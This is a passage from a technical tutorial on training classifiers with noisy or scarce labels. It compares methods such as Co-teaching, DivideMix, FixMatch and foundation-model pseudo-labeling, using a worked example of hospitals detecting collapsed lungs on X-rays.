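A more dangerous failure occurs when most of the labels in some group are wrong. The program labels 60% of small collapses as healthy. Plain training would give these images a confidence of 0.40 for "collapsed", GCE with q = 0.7 would give 0.21, and mean absolute error would give 0. The hospitals could still catch small collapses after plain training by lowering the alarm threshold, but not after training with mean absolute error, because small collapses and healthy lungs would get the same score.

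### Stopping before memorization

Robust losses delay memorization but don't always prevent it. Hu and Ma show that GCE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises quickly and then levels off or declines under several kinds of noise. The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy on a held-out validation set peaks, but the validation labels are usually noisy too.

With symmetric noise, wrong validation labels hardly matter, because they lower the score of every version of the model in much the same way. Ma and colleagues used noisy validation labels to choose when to stop training on PathMNIST with 50% symmetric noise, and got 93.0%, compared with 52.3% at the end of training. *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (2025) argues more generally that a large enough noisy validation set can replace a clean one.

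A noisy validation set can't identify the better model for the small collapses, however large the set is. The program labels 1,200 of the 2,000 small collapses as healthy and 800 as collapsed. A model that classifies all of them as healthy matches 1,200 labels, so it would score higher than a model that correctly classifies all of them as collapsed, which matches only 800.

Results on CheXpert also show the limits of validating on noisy labels. Ma and colleagues trained on five of its conditions, not including collapsed lung, and tested against radiologists' labels. Plain training peaked at 43.1% and finished at 37.1%. Stopping where the noisy validation score was highest gave 34.3%, which was worse than not stopping early.

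### Training on the examples with small losses

Since networks fit correct labels first, an example that still has a large loss after some training is more likely to have a wrong label. Co-teaching, a 2018 method, uses this to choose training examples:

1. Start two networks of the same design from different random parameters.
2. For each batch, let each network calculate the loss on every example and keep those with the smallest losses. The share it keeps starts at 100% and falls to one minus the noise rate.
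3. Update each network on the examples that the other one kept.
4. Repeat until training ends.

The exchange in step 3 matters because a network that chose its own examples would keep reinforcing its own mistakes. Two networks start out making somewhat different mistakes, but Sheng and colleagues point out that the networks grow more alike during training, so the benefit of the exchange fades.

Co-teaching works well when its assumptions hold. With 50% instance-dependent noise on PathMNIST, it finished at 86.5%, compared with 56.5% for plain training. But Ma and colleagues gave it the true noise rate, which developers rarely know.

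Co-teaching can also discard rare examples with correct labels. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images in which one class dominates, it discarded every correctly labeled example of two rare classes early in training and scored zero on both, even though the noise rate was only 20%. Overall accuracy showed only part of this failure, at 73.1% compared with 80.0% for plain training.

In a batch of 1,000 hospital images, about 38 labels would be wrong, so Co-teaching would drop 38 examples. If both networks had learned that small collapses are healthy, the examples with the largest losses would be 18 false alarms, 8 missed larger collapses and the 8 correctly labeled small collapses. Co-teaching would drop all of these and keep the 12 small collapses labeled healthy. It drops examples automatically, whereas an expert auditing the flagged examples might notice that some labels were correct.

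Newer methods try to relax these requirements. Sheng and colleagues avoid needing a noise rate by training one network on several candidate labels per image and another on classes the image probably does not belong to. In *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2025) weight each example by estimates of how clean its label is and how hard the example is. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on six benchmarks and nearly 75% less storage and computing time. Keeping a separate quota for each class would protect rare classes but not small collapses, which are a subgroup with no label of its own.

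### Treating suspect labels as missing

Dropping an example wastes its image as well as its label. DivideMix, from 2020, discards only the label. After a short warm-up on all the data, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the losses, one for the low losses and one for the high. For an example with loss ℓ, the probability that it belongs to the low-loss group is

w = π₁N₁(ℓ) / (π₁N₁(ℓ) + π₂N₂(ℓ))

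Here N₁ and N₂ are the heights of the two curves at ℓ, and π₁ and π₂ are the estimated shares of examples in each group. Examples with w above a chosen threshold keep their labels. The method discards the other labels, and the networks learn from those examples through pseudo-labels, as in semi-supervised learning. As in Co-teaching, each of the two networks sorts the data for the other.

DivideMix does not need the noise rate, and it tolerates some sorting mistakes. With 50% instance-dependent noise on PathMNIST, it still finished at 82.4%, even though many wrong labels remained in the supposedly clean group. However, it needs the two groups of losses to be distinct. If the histogram of losses has one peak instead of two, or if nearly all the unlabeled examples come from one class, DivideMix is probably splitting the examples by difficulty.

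### What happens with real errors

Ma and colleagues tested the same methods on labels with synthetic noise and on CheXpert's real labels, and the methods' ranking nearly reversed. The table shows accuracy over the last five passes through the data. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) is a robust loss that adds a reversed cross-entropy term to the ordinary one.

| Method | PathMNIST, 50% instance-dependent noise | CheXpert, real noise |
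|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 56.5% | 37.1% |
| VolMinNet (transition matrix) | 54.0% | 28.6% |
| SCE (robust loss) | 56.2% | 40.5% |
| Co-teaching (small-loss selection) | 86.5% | 35.3% |
| DivideMix (suspect labels as missing) | 82.4% | 21.2% |

Eight of the ten methods tested did worse than plain training on CheXpert, and eight did worse on a large set of retinal photographs. On a smaller retinal set, Co-teaching failed completely on the two most severe of the five disease grades.

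Class imbalance explains part of this. Ma and colleagues modified two of the semi-supervised methods, mainly by giving each class its own threshold and adding a robust loss. This raised the score of one, DISC, from 31.4% to 40.7% on CheXpert, which only matches SCE, a far simpler method.

Another cause is that real errors tend to resemble one another. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, tested this by degrading CIFAR-10 images with blur, low contrast and similar effects, then using labels from classifiers given only the degraded versions. They compared these labels with an existing benchmark whose wrong labels come from weak classifiers given normal images. With 48% wrong labels on that benchmark, Co-teaching reached 65.8% and plain training 63.3%. With 47% wrong labels caused by low contrast, Co-teaching reached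 only 42.8% and plain training 59.1%.

The wrong labels on the degraded images were concentrated in a few classes. Low contrast raised the share of "cat" labels by 19 percentage points, and only 26% of the images labeled "cat" were cats. A network can learn the pattern in thousands of consistent wrong labels early, so their losses are small and selecting examples by small loss keeps them. The 42.8% figure comes from training on the original, undegraded images, so the labels alone were enough to cause the failure.

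DivideMix also did worse than plain training in these tests, but it had already done so at 11% noise (69.2% against 84.4%). Its settings may have been poor, so the Co-teaching result is better evidence. Noise this heavy is also far above the hospitals' 3.8%. At noise rates up to about 20%, Co-teaching did slightly better than plain training on both benchmarks.

Published comparisons may also depend on tuning that a developer cannot reproduce. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that developers typically have only noisy validation labels for choosing a model's settings. *crowd-hpo* (2025) found that, on data labeled by many workers, tuning with clean validation labels greatly improved results over default settings and changed which methods ranked highest. In Hu and Ma's tests at 40% class-conditional noise, adjusting BEF to the type of noise raised its accuracy from 80.7%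 to 84.0%, so developers who don't know what type of noise they have should expect the lower figure.

### Noise in pretraining data

Many models are pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on a smaller one for the task. Errors in the pretraining labels often do less harm, because fine-tuning can override them. *Good Enough?* (Jaus, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the organ outlines in four collections of CT scans with outlines drawn by seven different models. Better outlines gave clearly better results when networks were tested directly after training on them, especially in small datasets, but label quality hardly mattered when the networks were first fine-tuned on clean data. Even pretraining on the worst outlines, which scored 39 out of 100 for overlap with the originals in one collection, beat no pretraining.

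*Learning with Noisy Foundation Models* (2024) found that slight noise in pretraining labels can improve performance on data similar to the training data, but always worsens it on data that differs substantially. This is compatible with the more reassuring result from Jaus and colleagues, since they tested on scans from the same datasets they had used for fine-tuning. A hospital whose images differ from the fine-tuning set can't assume that fine-tuning has removed all the harm from noisy pretraining labels.

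Developers can also leave labels out of pretraining. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) pretrained networks on the images of a noisy dataset without its labels, then trained them with the labels as usual. This improved both accuracy and the detection of label errors.

Language models learn during pretraining to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the text itself provides the labels. Their tolerance of noisy text remains underexplored, according to *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026). In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), Zhang, Garg and colleagues added random tokens to clean text and trained each setup 20 times. In some runs, the loss rose and did not recover, which never happened on clean text. Random tokens drawn from a set of five caused this more often than tokens drawn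 from the full vocabulary of 200,000, and the choice of those five made almost no difference.

Deeper models were more likely to fail. One with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. These rates may not carry over to current models, because the largest model tested had 5.2 billion parameters and none of the models had a normalization step that helps keep training stable. Zhang and colleagues also found that internal attention scores are much lower in runs that fail because of noise than in runs that fail because the learning rate is too high, so developers can use the scores to tell whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate.

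### Labels written by language models

Developers increasingly use a large language model to label training data for a smaller one, which inherits the larger model's errors. Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik studied this problem in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), where the task was to find and classify names in text. They measured F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of marked names that are right. On the OntoNotes dataset, the large model scored 66.2 when prompted directly. A small model scored 65.5 when trained on the large model's labels and 82.0 when trained on clean labels.

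The kinds of errors varied with the prompt as well as the model. Some label sets mostly missed names, while others marked names that weren't there. Ignoring suspect labels only for the most common kind of error usually worked best, raising F1 by 0.8 to 2.0 points on average, depending on the dataset. Using a single rule to ignore all suspect labels lowered F1 from 69.6 to 64.4 on a set of biomedical texts.

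Robust training therefore recovered only a small part of the 16.5-point gap on OntoNotes. Both labeling models date from 2025, and stronger ones would presumably make fewer errors. Their remaining errors would likely be on difficult or ambiguous text, where noise is hardest to correct.

### Choosing between relabeling and robust training

The choice depends less on the overall share of wrong labels than on whether the correct label is clearly the most common one in every group that matters. If it is, a developer can train on the labels as they are, with early stopping or a robust loss. If about half or fewer of a group's labels are correct, experts should relabel that group first. Without that group's error rates, none of the methods above can reliably recover an answer that most of its labels contradict.

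If the hospitals' 1,800 false alarms are scattered over ordinary healthy images, 98% of such images still have the correct label, and a model can learn that label despite the errors. But more small collapses are labeled healthy (1,200) than are labeled correctly (800). Experts should look for these mislabeled collapses first, even though checking the positive labels would remove more errors per hour.

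Experts may not need to read all 90,200 negatives to find the mislabeled collapses. If a plainly trained network can recognize small collapses, it gives them a confidence of about 0.4 before it memorizes the labels, compared with about 0.02 for healthy lungs. Experts could then read the negatives with the highest confidence first. Correcting half of the 1,200 mislabeled small collapses would raise the share with correct labels from 40% to 70%. If the network can't distinguish small collapses from healthy lungs, the ranking won't find them, and the hospitals would have to read negatives at random or look for other clues in the patients' records.

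Relabeling is also more worthwhile when the dataset is small or when the model trained on it will be used without fine-tuning. For a large pretraining set, Jaus and colleagues advise spending the experts' time on the fine-tuning data instead.

The hospitals could use the 1,000 expert-read training images for fine-tuning or for choosing between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues cite 2023 work on weakly labeled text, which found that a small clean set is better used for fine-tuning. These images include only about 20 small collapses, too few for the hospitals to compare many settings reliably. They could set aside a few hundred images to compare plain training with one or two alternatives chosen in advance, and fine-tune on the rest.

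## Training with few labels and many unlabeled examples

If the hospitals decide not to trust the extracted labels, they still have 1,000 expert-read training images and 100,000 X-rays without labels. Semi-supervised learning uses both to train a model. The model learns what a collapsed lung looks like from the labeled images and uses the unlabeled ones to learn which images resemble one another. This helps if similar images usually have the same diagnosis.

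### When unlabeled data can help

Most semi-supervised methods rely on some version of that condition. The smoothness assumption is that similar examples probably have the same label. The cluster assumption is that examples form groups and the boundary between classes runs through the sparse regions between groups.

The manifold assumption is that real data lie on a thin, curved surface (a manifold) within the space of all possible inputs. An X-ray may have a million pixels, but real X-rays differ in far fewer ways, such as body size, posture, exposure and disease. Two X-rays count as similar if a short path along the surface connects them, even if most of their pixels differ.

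Suppose a single measurement from 0 to 10 summarizes each X-ray, and the hospitals have labeled only two X-rays, a healthy lung at 0 and a collapsed one at 6. From these two alone, a model puts the boundary halfway between them, at 3. The unlabeled X-rays are spread evenly over the ranges 0 to 4 and 6 to 10, with none in between. If the lower group is healthy lungs and the upper group is collapsed ones, moving the boundary into the gap, to 5, corrects the model's errors on the quarter of healthy lungs that measure between 3 and 4.

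Suppose the gap separates two X-ray machines instead of two diagnoses, and every lung measuring above 3 has collapsed. The original boundary was right, and moving it to 5 makes the model miss every collapse between 3 and 4. The measurements and the two labels are the same in both cases, so the hospitals need medical knowledge or more labels to tell which case they are in.

Adding pseudo-labels can raise or lower accuracy on real data. Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026), in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*, trained models on 30 labeled examples per class. Adding pseudo-labels raised accuracy from 94.1% to 96.5% at telling handwritten 4s from 9s, which form well-separated groups. It lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 66.3% at predicting credit defaults from tables of customer data. Small lung collapses may be more like the credit data, because they can shade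 gradually into healthy lungs.

### Pseudo-labels, altered views and averaged teachers

Self-training is the oldest of the common methods:

1. Train a model on the labeled examples.
2. Use it to predict a class for every unlabeled example.
3. Keep the predictions whose confidence reaches a threshold τ, and treat them as pseudo-labels.
4. Train again on the labeled and pseudo-labeled examples together.
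5. Repeat until few new examples reach the threshold.

According to *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025), self-training can work as well as training on true labels if the model's confident predictions are correct and each round makes it more confident about the remaining examples. If the confident predictions are wrong, the model learns its own mistakes, a problem called confirmation bias. The model also learns slowly from the examples it keeps, because it is already confident about them. For example, if it gives an image a 0.97 probability of being "collapsed", the loss on that pseudo-label is only −ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03.

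Consistency training needs no pseudo-labels. It gives the model two randomly altered views of the same unlabeled image, for example shifted by a few pixels, and penalizes any difference between the predictions:

loss = Σ_c (p(c | view 1) − p(c | view 2))²

If the model assigns "collapsed" a probability of 0.9 on one view and 0.6 on the other, the consistency loss is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A model that gave every image the same answer would have zero consistency loss, so the model still needs the labeled examples to learn the difference between the classes.

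Mean Teacher, from 2017, makes the target steadier. It keeps a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose parameters are a running average of those of the network in training, the student:

θ(teacher) ← β θ(teacher) + (1 − β) θ(student)

With β = 0.999, the average covers roughly the last thousand steps, so one bad batch barely changes the teacher. The student and teacher receive differently altered versions of each image, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions.

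### FixMatch, step by step

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined pseudo-labels with consistency. Their method uses weak alterations, such as a flip or a small shift, to produce the pseudo-label. It then trains on a strong alteration, which distorts the image's colors, contrast or shape and blanks out a square. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images.
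2. Weakly alter the labeled images and calculate their average cross-entropy, L(labeled).
3. Weakly alter each unlabeled image and record the model's confidence in each class.
4. If the highest confidence is at least τ = 0.95, make that class the pseudo-label. Otherwise, skip the image in this step.
5. Strongly alter each image that has a pseudo-label, and calculate the cross-entropy between the pseudo-label and the model's new prediction.
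6. Add up these losses and divide by 448, counting skipped images as zero. This gives L(unlabeled).
7. Update the model to reduce L(labeled) + λ L(unlabeled), where λ sets the weight of the unlabeled images and is usually 1.

In symbols, with n unlabeled images in the batch, q as the highest confidence on the weak view and ŷ as the class that has it:

L(unlabeled) = (1/n) Σ [q ≥ τ] × (−ln p(ŷ | strong view))

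The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model gives "collapsed" a probability of 0.97 on the weak view of an X-ray, so that becomes the image's pseudo-label. On the strong view, it gives "collapsed" only 0.70. The loss for this image is −ln 0.70 = 0.36, about twelve times the 0.03 that the weak view would have produced. A second X-ray reaches only 0.80 on its weak view, so its bracket is 0 and it adds nothing to the loss. If these were the only two unlabeled images, L(unlabeled) would be 0.36 / 2 = 0.18.

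Sohn and colleagues used the same network and code to compare FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with earlier methods, including the Π-model, a simple form of consistency training. The table gives test accuracy for different numbers of labels.

| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only, strongly altered | 36.0% | 60.9% | 87.3% |
| Π-model | not reported | 45.7% | 86.0% |
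| Pseudo-labels | not reported | 50.2% | 83.9% |
| Mean Teacher | not reported | 67.7% | 90.8% |
| FixMatch | 86.2% | 94.9% | 95.7% |

FixMatch with 40 labels nearly matched labeled-only training with 4,000. Of three other methods that used only weak alterations, Mean Teacher did better than labeled-only training with strong alterations, while the Π-model and pseudo-labels did worse. When Sohn and colleagues replaced FixMatch's strong alterations with weak ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

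An alteration must not change the correct label. Sohn and colleagues didn't flip images of house numbers, because a mirrored digit may no longer be a valid one. With chest X-rays, blanking out a square could hide the thin strip of air that shows a small lung collapse. FixMatch would then train the model to answer "collapsed" for an image with no visible sign of it.

Lowering the threshold produces more pseudo-labels, but a larger share of them are wrong. In a test with 250 labels, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.25 raised the share of wrong pseudo-labels from 3.5% to 6.4% and the test error from 4.8% to 6.4%. Raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 left out more images but barely changed the test error.

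Results with very few labels also depend on which images are labeled. With one label per class, FixMatch reached a median accuracy of 78% when the labeled images were highly typical of their classes, but only 10%, no better than guessing, when they were outliers.

### FlexMatch and SoftMatch

A fixed threshold favors classes that a model learns easily. *FlexMatch* (2021) introduced a separate threshold for each class, based on the number of unlabeled images that the model confidently assigns to it. In its simplest form:

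threshold for class c = τ × (confident predictions for c) / (most confident predictions for any class)

This lets in more pseudo-labels from classes the model finds hard. But *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) points out that the method assumes the classes are equally common. The hospitals have nine images without a collapsed lung for every image with one. Even if the model were confident and correct on every image, the threshold for "collapsed" would drop to 0.95/9, or about 0.11. The leading class in a yes-or-no task always has a probability of at least 0.5, so every image the model rated even slightly more likely than not to show a collapse would get that pseudo-label.

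SoftMatch, from 2023, replaces the cutoff with a weight. An image gets full weight if the model's confidence in its prediction is at or above the model's average, and below that the weight falls along a bell curve. If the average is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.10, the X-ray that FixMatch skipped because its confidence was 0.80 gets a weight of e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

Researchers are still looking for ways to use the low-confidence images. In *Integrating Distribution Matching into Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Labeled and Unlabeled Data*, Nakayama and Okuda (2026) took a method that trains on all the images and added a term that aligns the average features of labeled and unlabeled ones. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 77.3% to 90.6% with four labels per class, but lowered it from 94.5% to 93.7% with 25. They don't report how much their results varied across repeated runs,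 and runs with so few labels vary a lot. On one set of 40 labels, FixMatch's error ranged from 5.5% to 13.3% depending only on the random seed.

### Starting from a foundation model

FixMatch and its successors were designed for networks that start from random parameters and must learn what images look like as well as how to classify them. Developers now usually fine-tune a vision foundation model, which is a network pretrained on millions or billions of images. Recent semi-supervised methods still use pseudo-labels and altered views, but mostly to adapt these pretrained networks.

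Zhang and colleagues tested whether unlabeled data still helps in this situation. The usual benchmarks had become too easy because a simple classifier on top of a frozen foundation model, DINOv2, scored 91.7% on CIFAR-10. They therefore chose six datasets on which frozen models do worse and tested each with two different amounts of labeled data, giving 12 settings.

| Task | Training images | Classes | Labels per class |
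|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 3,008 | 47 | 3 or 6 |
| Indoor and outdoor scenes | 49,601 | 397 | 3 or 6 |
| Satellite and aerial views | 20,160 | 45 | 1 or 2 |
| Severity of diabetic eye disease | 36,825 | 5 | 40 or 80 |
| Counting objects in synthetic images | 56,000 | 8 | 10 or 20 |
| Distances in driving scenes | 5,416 | 4 | 5 or 10 |

The experiments used DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. Fine-tuning adjusted either every parameter or only a small number of added ones. LoRA, a common method of the second kind, freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer calculates Wx + BAx. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 parameters, while B and A can together have only 6,144.

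Choosing settings fairly is difficult when labels are scarce, because tuning on a large labeled validation set uses labels that the method is supposed to do without. Zhang and colleagues instead ranked every combination of settings on seven measures computed from unlabeled validation images, then chose the combination with the best average rank. Four of the measures assess how well the predicted classes match natural clusters in the data. On average, the chosen combination's accuracy was 2.6 points below that of the best available one, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. Because this procedure partly relies on the cluster assumption, it may choose badly on tasks where semi-supervised learning also fails.

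The next table gives average accuracy over the 12 settings. *Erasing the Bias* (Gan and Wei, 2024) introduces FineSSL, a method designed for foundation models that tries to correct the pretrained model's biases.

| Method | CLIP, all parameters | CLIP, LoRA | DINOv2, all parameters | DINOv2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 47.4% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 43.7% | 53.7% | 38.3% | 47.6% |
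| FlexMatch | 45.3% | 56.2% | 37.5% | 48.6% |
| SoftMatch | 46.3% | 59.7% | 40.1% | 50.2% |
| FineSSL | 19.5% | 53.9% | 23.9% | 49.8% |

Only FlexMatch and SoftMatch beat the labeled-only baseline, and only with CLIP and LoRA. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy pseudo-labels damage what the foundation model learned in pretraining when every parameter is trained. The final version of *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* concludes that fine-tuning a few parameters on labeled data "often surpasses" the traditional semi-supervised methods.

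The comparison somewhat favors the labeled-only baseline. With LoRA, the baseline had 24 combinations of settings to choose from and up to 50 passes through the data, while the semi-supervised methods had three learning rates and 30 passes. Results also varied widely around the averages. With CLIP and LoRA, SoftMatch raised accuracy on satellite and aerial views from 59.5% to 78.7% with one label per class, but lowered it on driving distances from 60.1% to 42.9% with five labels per class. On the eye images with 40 labels per grade, SoftMatch raised CLIP's score from 35.4% to 42.1% but lowered DINOv2's from 40.7% to 32.1%.

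### Pseudo-labels from several models

A labeled-only model that matches the semi-supervised methods should also produce pseudo-labels good enough to train on. Zhang and colleagues used this to build a simpler method:

1. Fine-tune CLIP and DINOv2 on the labeled images, each with LoRA and with another method that adds a few parameters (AdaptFormer), to get four models.
2. Let each model choose one class for every unlabeled image.
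3. Average the four choices. If three models choose "collapsed" and one chooses "healthy", the pseudo-label is 0.75 collapsed and 0.25 healthy.
4. Start again from an original foundation model and fine-tune it on these averages.

The method uses every unlabeled image once, with no threshold. It averages the models' choices instead of their confidences because the models are calibrated differently. If three models give "collapsed" a confidence of 0.60 and an overconfident fourth gives it 0.01, the average is 0.45, so the fourth model alone would change the answer to "healthy".

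With CLIP and LoRA, training on one model's own pseudo-labels averaged 54.7%, slightly below the labeled-only 55.7%. Using both fine-tuning methods on CLIP raised this to 59.3%, and adding DINOv2 raised it to 60.5%. Gains shrank with more models, and the paper recommends two to four sources. Some of the improvement may come from combining two foundation models rather than from the unlabeled images. If four models all miss small collapses, combining them would still produce the wrong pseudo-label.

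### Where unlabeled data still helps

A more recent comparison is more favorable to unlabeled data. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation*, also froze a foundation model and trained LoRA modules. On CIFAR-100 with four labels per class, FixMatch scored 77.3% and labeled-only training 64.4%. With 100 labels per class, the scores were closer, at 86.4% and 84.6%.

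Different datasets probably explain much of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues. CIFAR-100 consists of ordinary photographs, and foundation models already separate its classes well, so their confident predictions are usually right. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where foundation models separate the classes less well. Medical images may be more like those tasks, although a foundation model pretrained on X-rays could change that.

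Liu and colleagues' own method trains separate LoRA modules on high-, medium- and low-confidence images. High-confidence images get ordinary pseudo-labels. For medium-confidence images, the model learns to match the weak view's class probabilities rather than a single label. For low-confidence images, training discourages the model from assigning too high a probability to its top class. On food photographs with two labeled images per class, this method scored 88.4%, compared with 87.7% for a single LoRA module with as many parameters, so most of the benefit came from simpler methods.

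Unlabeled data can also help with language tasks, where rewording a text takes the place of altering an image. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) reports gains of 4% to 5% in classifying prompts with 200 labels, although on one benchmark the benefit disappeared as the amount of data grew. In *TraPO* (2025), which trains language models to reason, 4,000 labeled and 16,000 unlabeled problems gave better results than 45,000 labeled ones. The method uses training on the labeled problems to decide which unlabeled ones to trust, so it works poorly if that training brings little improvement.

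A foundation model can supply pseudo-labels before anyone has labeled an example, but *Enhancing Semi-Supervised Learning with Zero-Shot Pseudolabels* warns that using them uncritically can reduce performance when the model doesn't suit the task.

### Rewriting the loss without assuming clusters

Another approach uses unlabeled data without guessing any labels. Let π be the share of collapsed lungs, and let ℓ(healthy) be the loss an image would have if its label were "healthy". The average of ℓ(healthy) over all unlabeled images mixes collapsed and healthy lungs in known proportions, so subtracting the collapsed part leaves the healthy part:

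(1 − π) × average ℓ(healthy) over healthy lungs = average ℓ(healthy) over all images − π × average ℓ(healthy) over collapsed lungs

Suppose π is 0.10, the average loss over all images is 0.30, and the average loss over the expert-labeled collapses is 2.10. The healthy lungs then contribute 0.30 − 0.10 × 2.10 = 0.09 to the total loss, or 0.10 per healthy lung. The calculation doesn't require the classes to form clusters.

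This estimate and the ordinary one from labeled healthy lungs are both right on average but have different random errors, so a weighted mix can be more precise than either. Researchers had used such mixes for yes-or-no tasks since 2017. Hirose and colleagues extended them to any number of classes and derived the weights that minimize variance. With 30 labels per class, their method scored 78.9% on credit defaults, where the classes don't form clusters, compared with 78.6% for labeled-only training and 66.3% for pseudo-labels. On the handwritten digits, where the classes do form clusters, it scored 95.6%, between labeled-only training (94.1%) and pseudo-labels (96.5%).

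The method still assumes that the labeled examples are typical of their classes and that the developer knows how common each class is. If the hospitals entered 5% instead of 10%, the healthy lungs' contribution would be estimated at 0.195, more than twice the correct value. A flexible network can also push the estimate below zero by overfitting, as can happen with backward correction for noisy labels. Hirose and colleagues prevent this by replacing negative estimates with zero.

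### Choosing between more labels and unlabeled data

Developers should first fine-tune a current foundation model on the labeled examples alone, with strong data augmentation and carefully chosen hyperparameters. Without this baseline, they can't tell whether unlabeled data has improved the results.

The next choice is between buying more labels and doing the work needed to use unlabeled data. Zhang and colleagues tested each dataset with two numbers of labels, which allows a rough comparison. CLIP fine-tuned with LoRA on the smaller number of labels alone averaged 51.4% accuracy over the six datasets. Adding unlabeled data raised the average to 53.3% with SoftMatch and to 55.5% with pseudo-labels from four models. Doubling the number of labels, without any unlabeled data, raised it to 60.0%. This took only 45 more labels for the satellite and aerial views and 200 more for the eye images.

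In Liu and colleagues' experiments on food photographs, however, FixMatch scored 85.1% with four labels per class, while training on labeled images alone scored 82.3% with ten. Using unlabeled images therefore saved more than 600 labels across the 101 classes.

The hospitals can measure this trade-off on their own data. They could train the baseline once on 500 expert-read images and once on all 1,000, then train a semi-supervised model on the same 500 plus the unlabeled pool. If the semi-supervised model matches the baseline trained on 1,000, the pool is worth about 500 labels. At six seconds per image, experts could produce those labels in 50 minutes, and saving that time would hardly justify the extra work of semi-supervised training. If three readers each spent a minute per image, the labels would take 25 hours of expert time, and using the unlabeled pool might be the better option. Computation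 matters too, because each FixMatch step processes 960 image views, 15 times as many as training on its 64 labeled images alone.

The hospitals' pool also already has labels, even if some are wrong. Replacing them with pseudo-labels makes sense only if the pseudo-labels are more accurate. A model trained on about 100 expert-labeled collapses, only about 20 of them small, may not be accurate enough to produce such pseudo-labels.

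## Checking whether unlabeled data helps or harms

Suppose the hospitals use such a model anyway to label the 100,000 unlabeled X-rays, and keep every pseudo-label with a confidence of at least 0.95. That leaves 76,800, of which 97.7% are correct.

| | Pseudo-label "collapsed" | Pseudo-label "healthy" | Below the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly collapsed | 3,000 | 1,500 | 5,500 | 10,000 |
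| Truly not collapsed | 300 | 72,000 | 17,700 | 90,000 |
| Total | 3,300 | 73,500 | 23,200 | 100,000 |

The extracted labels are only 96.2% correct, but they correctly mark 8,000 collapsed lungs, compared with 3,000 for the pseudo-labels. Of the 4,500 accepted images that show a collapse, the model labeled 1,500 as healthy, or one in three. The pseudo-labels' overall accuracy stays high despite these errors because it includes 72,000 correctly labeled healthy lungs.

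### How a model confirms its own mistakes

Training on these pseudo-labels causes confirmation bias. Suppose 1,200 of the 1,500 mislabeled collapses are small. FixMatch gives the labeled and unlabeled images equal total weight. The 20 or so small collapses read by experts make up 2% of the labeled images, while the 1,200 mislabeled ones make up 1.2% of the unlabeled images, so the expert labels have more influence at first. But a large network can memorize 20 images. Their loss then falls to near zero and they stop correcting the model, while the pseudo-labels keep training it to call small collapses healthy.

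The errors also spread to similar images. If the model was 0.93 confident that another small collapse was healthy, a little more training can raise that confidence above the 0.95 threshold. Suppose the next round accepts 9,000 more healthy lungs, all labeled correctly, and 1,000 more collapses, 800 of them labeled healthy. Pseudo-label accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 97.0%, but the share of accepted collapses labeled healthy rises from 33% to 42%.

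Fewer labels make this worse. *When Confidence Fails* (2025) found that threshold-based methods for outlining objects grew overconfident and accepted many more false pseudo-labels as labeled images became scarcer.

One remedy penalizes the model when its predicted class shares differ from the known shares. In *Leveraging Label Proportion Prior for Class-Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026), this helped FixMatch's pseudo-labels recover significantly more of the rarest class without losing much of the most common one. The penalty works less well with small batches because their class shares vary more by chance. A random batch of 448 hospital X-rays would usually contain 32 to 58 collapses, but a batch of 32 could easily contain none or seven. A model could also avoid the penalty by predicting the right share of collapses but in the wrong images.

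### Who gains from unlabeled data

Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured how much each class or group gains:

benefit ratio = (accuracy with unlabeled data − labeled-only accuracy) / (accuracy with every label known − labeled-only accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the unlabeled examples helped as much as they would have with labels, and a negative ratio means they did harm. If a labeled-only model catches 40% of small collapses, a fully labeled one would catch 80%, and the semi-supervised one catches 30%, the ratio is −0.25.

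Classes that a model already recognized well tended to gain most from unlabeled data. On CIFAR-10, the semi-supervised method MixMatch steadily improved at recognizing cars but not dogs, and when half of the classes had only 12 labels each, it got worse at recognizing dogs. Zhu and colleagues also trained a detector of toxic comments on 400 labels and split the results into eight groups, by the race a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic. The groups' benefit ratios ranged from −14% to 29%, and three were negative. Balancing the groups in both the labeled and unlabeled data left one negative ratio, and doubling the labels as well left none. Zhu and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary.

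Their explanation is that pseudo-labels are instance-dependent noise, with the most errors where the first model was weakest. They bound the error after one round of pseudo-labeling, with probability 1 − δ. For confident pseudo-labels, the bound is roughly

error ≤ labeled-only error × (N_U / N) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / N)

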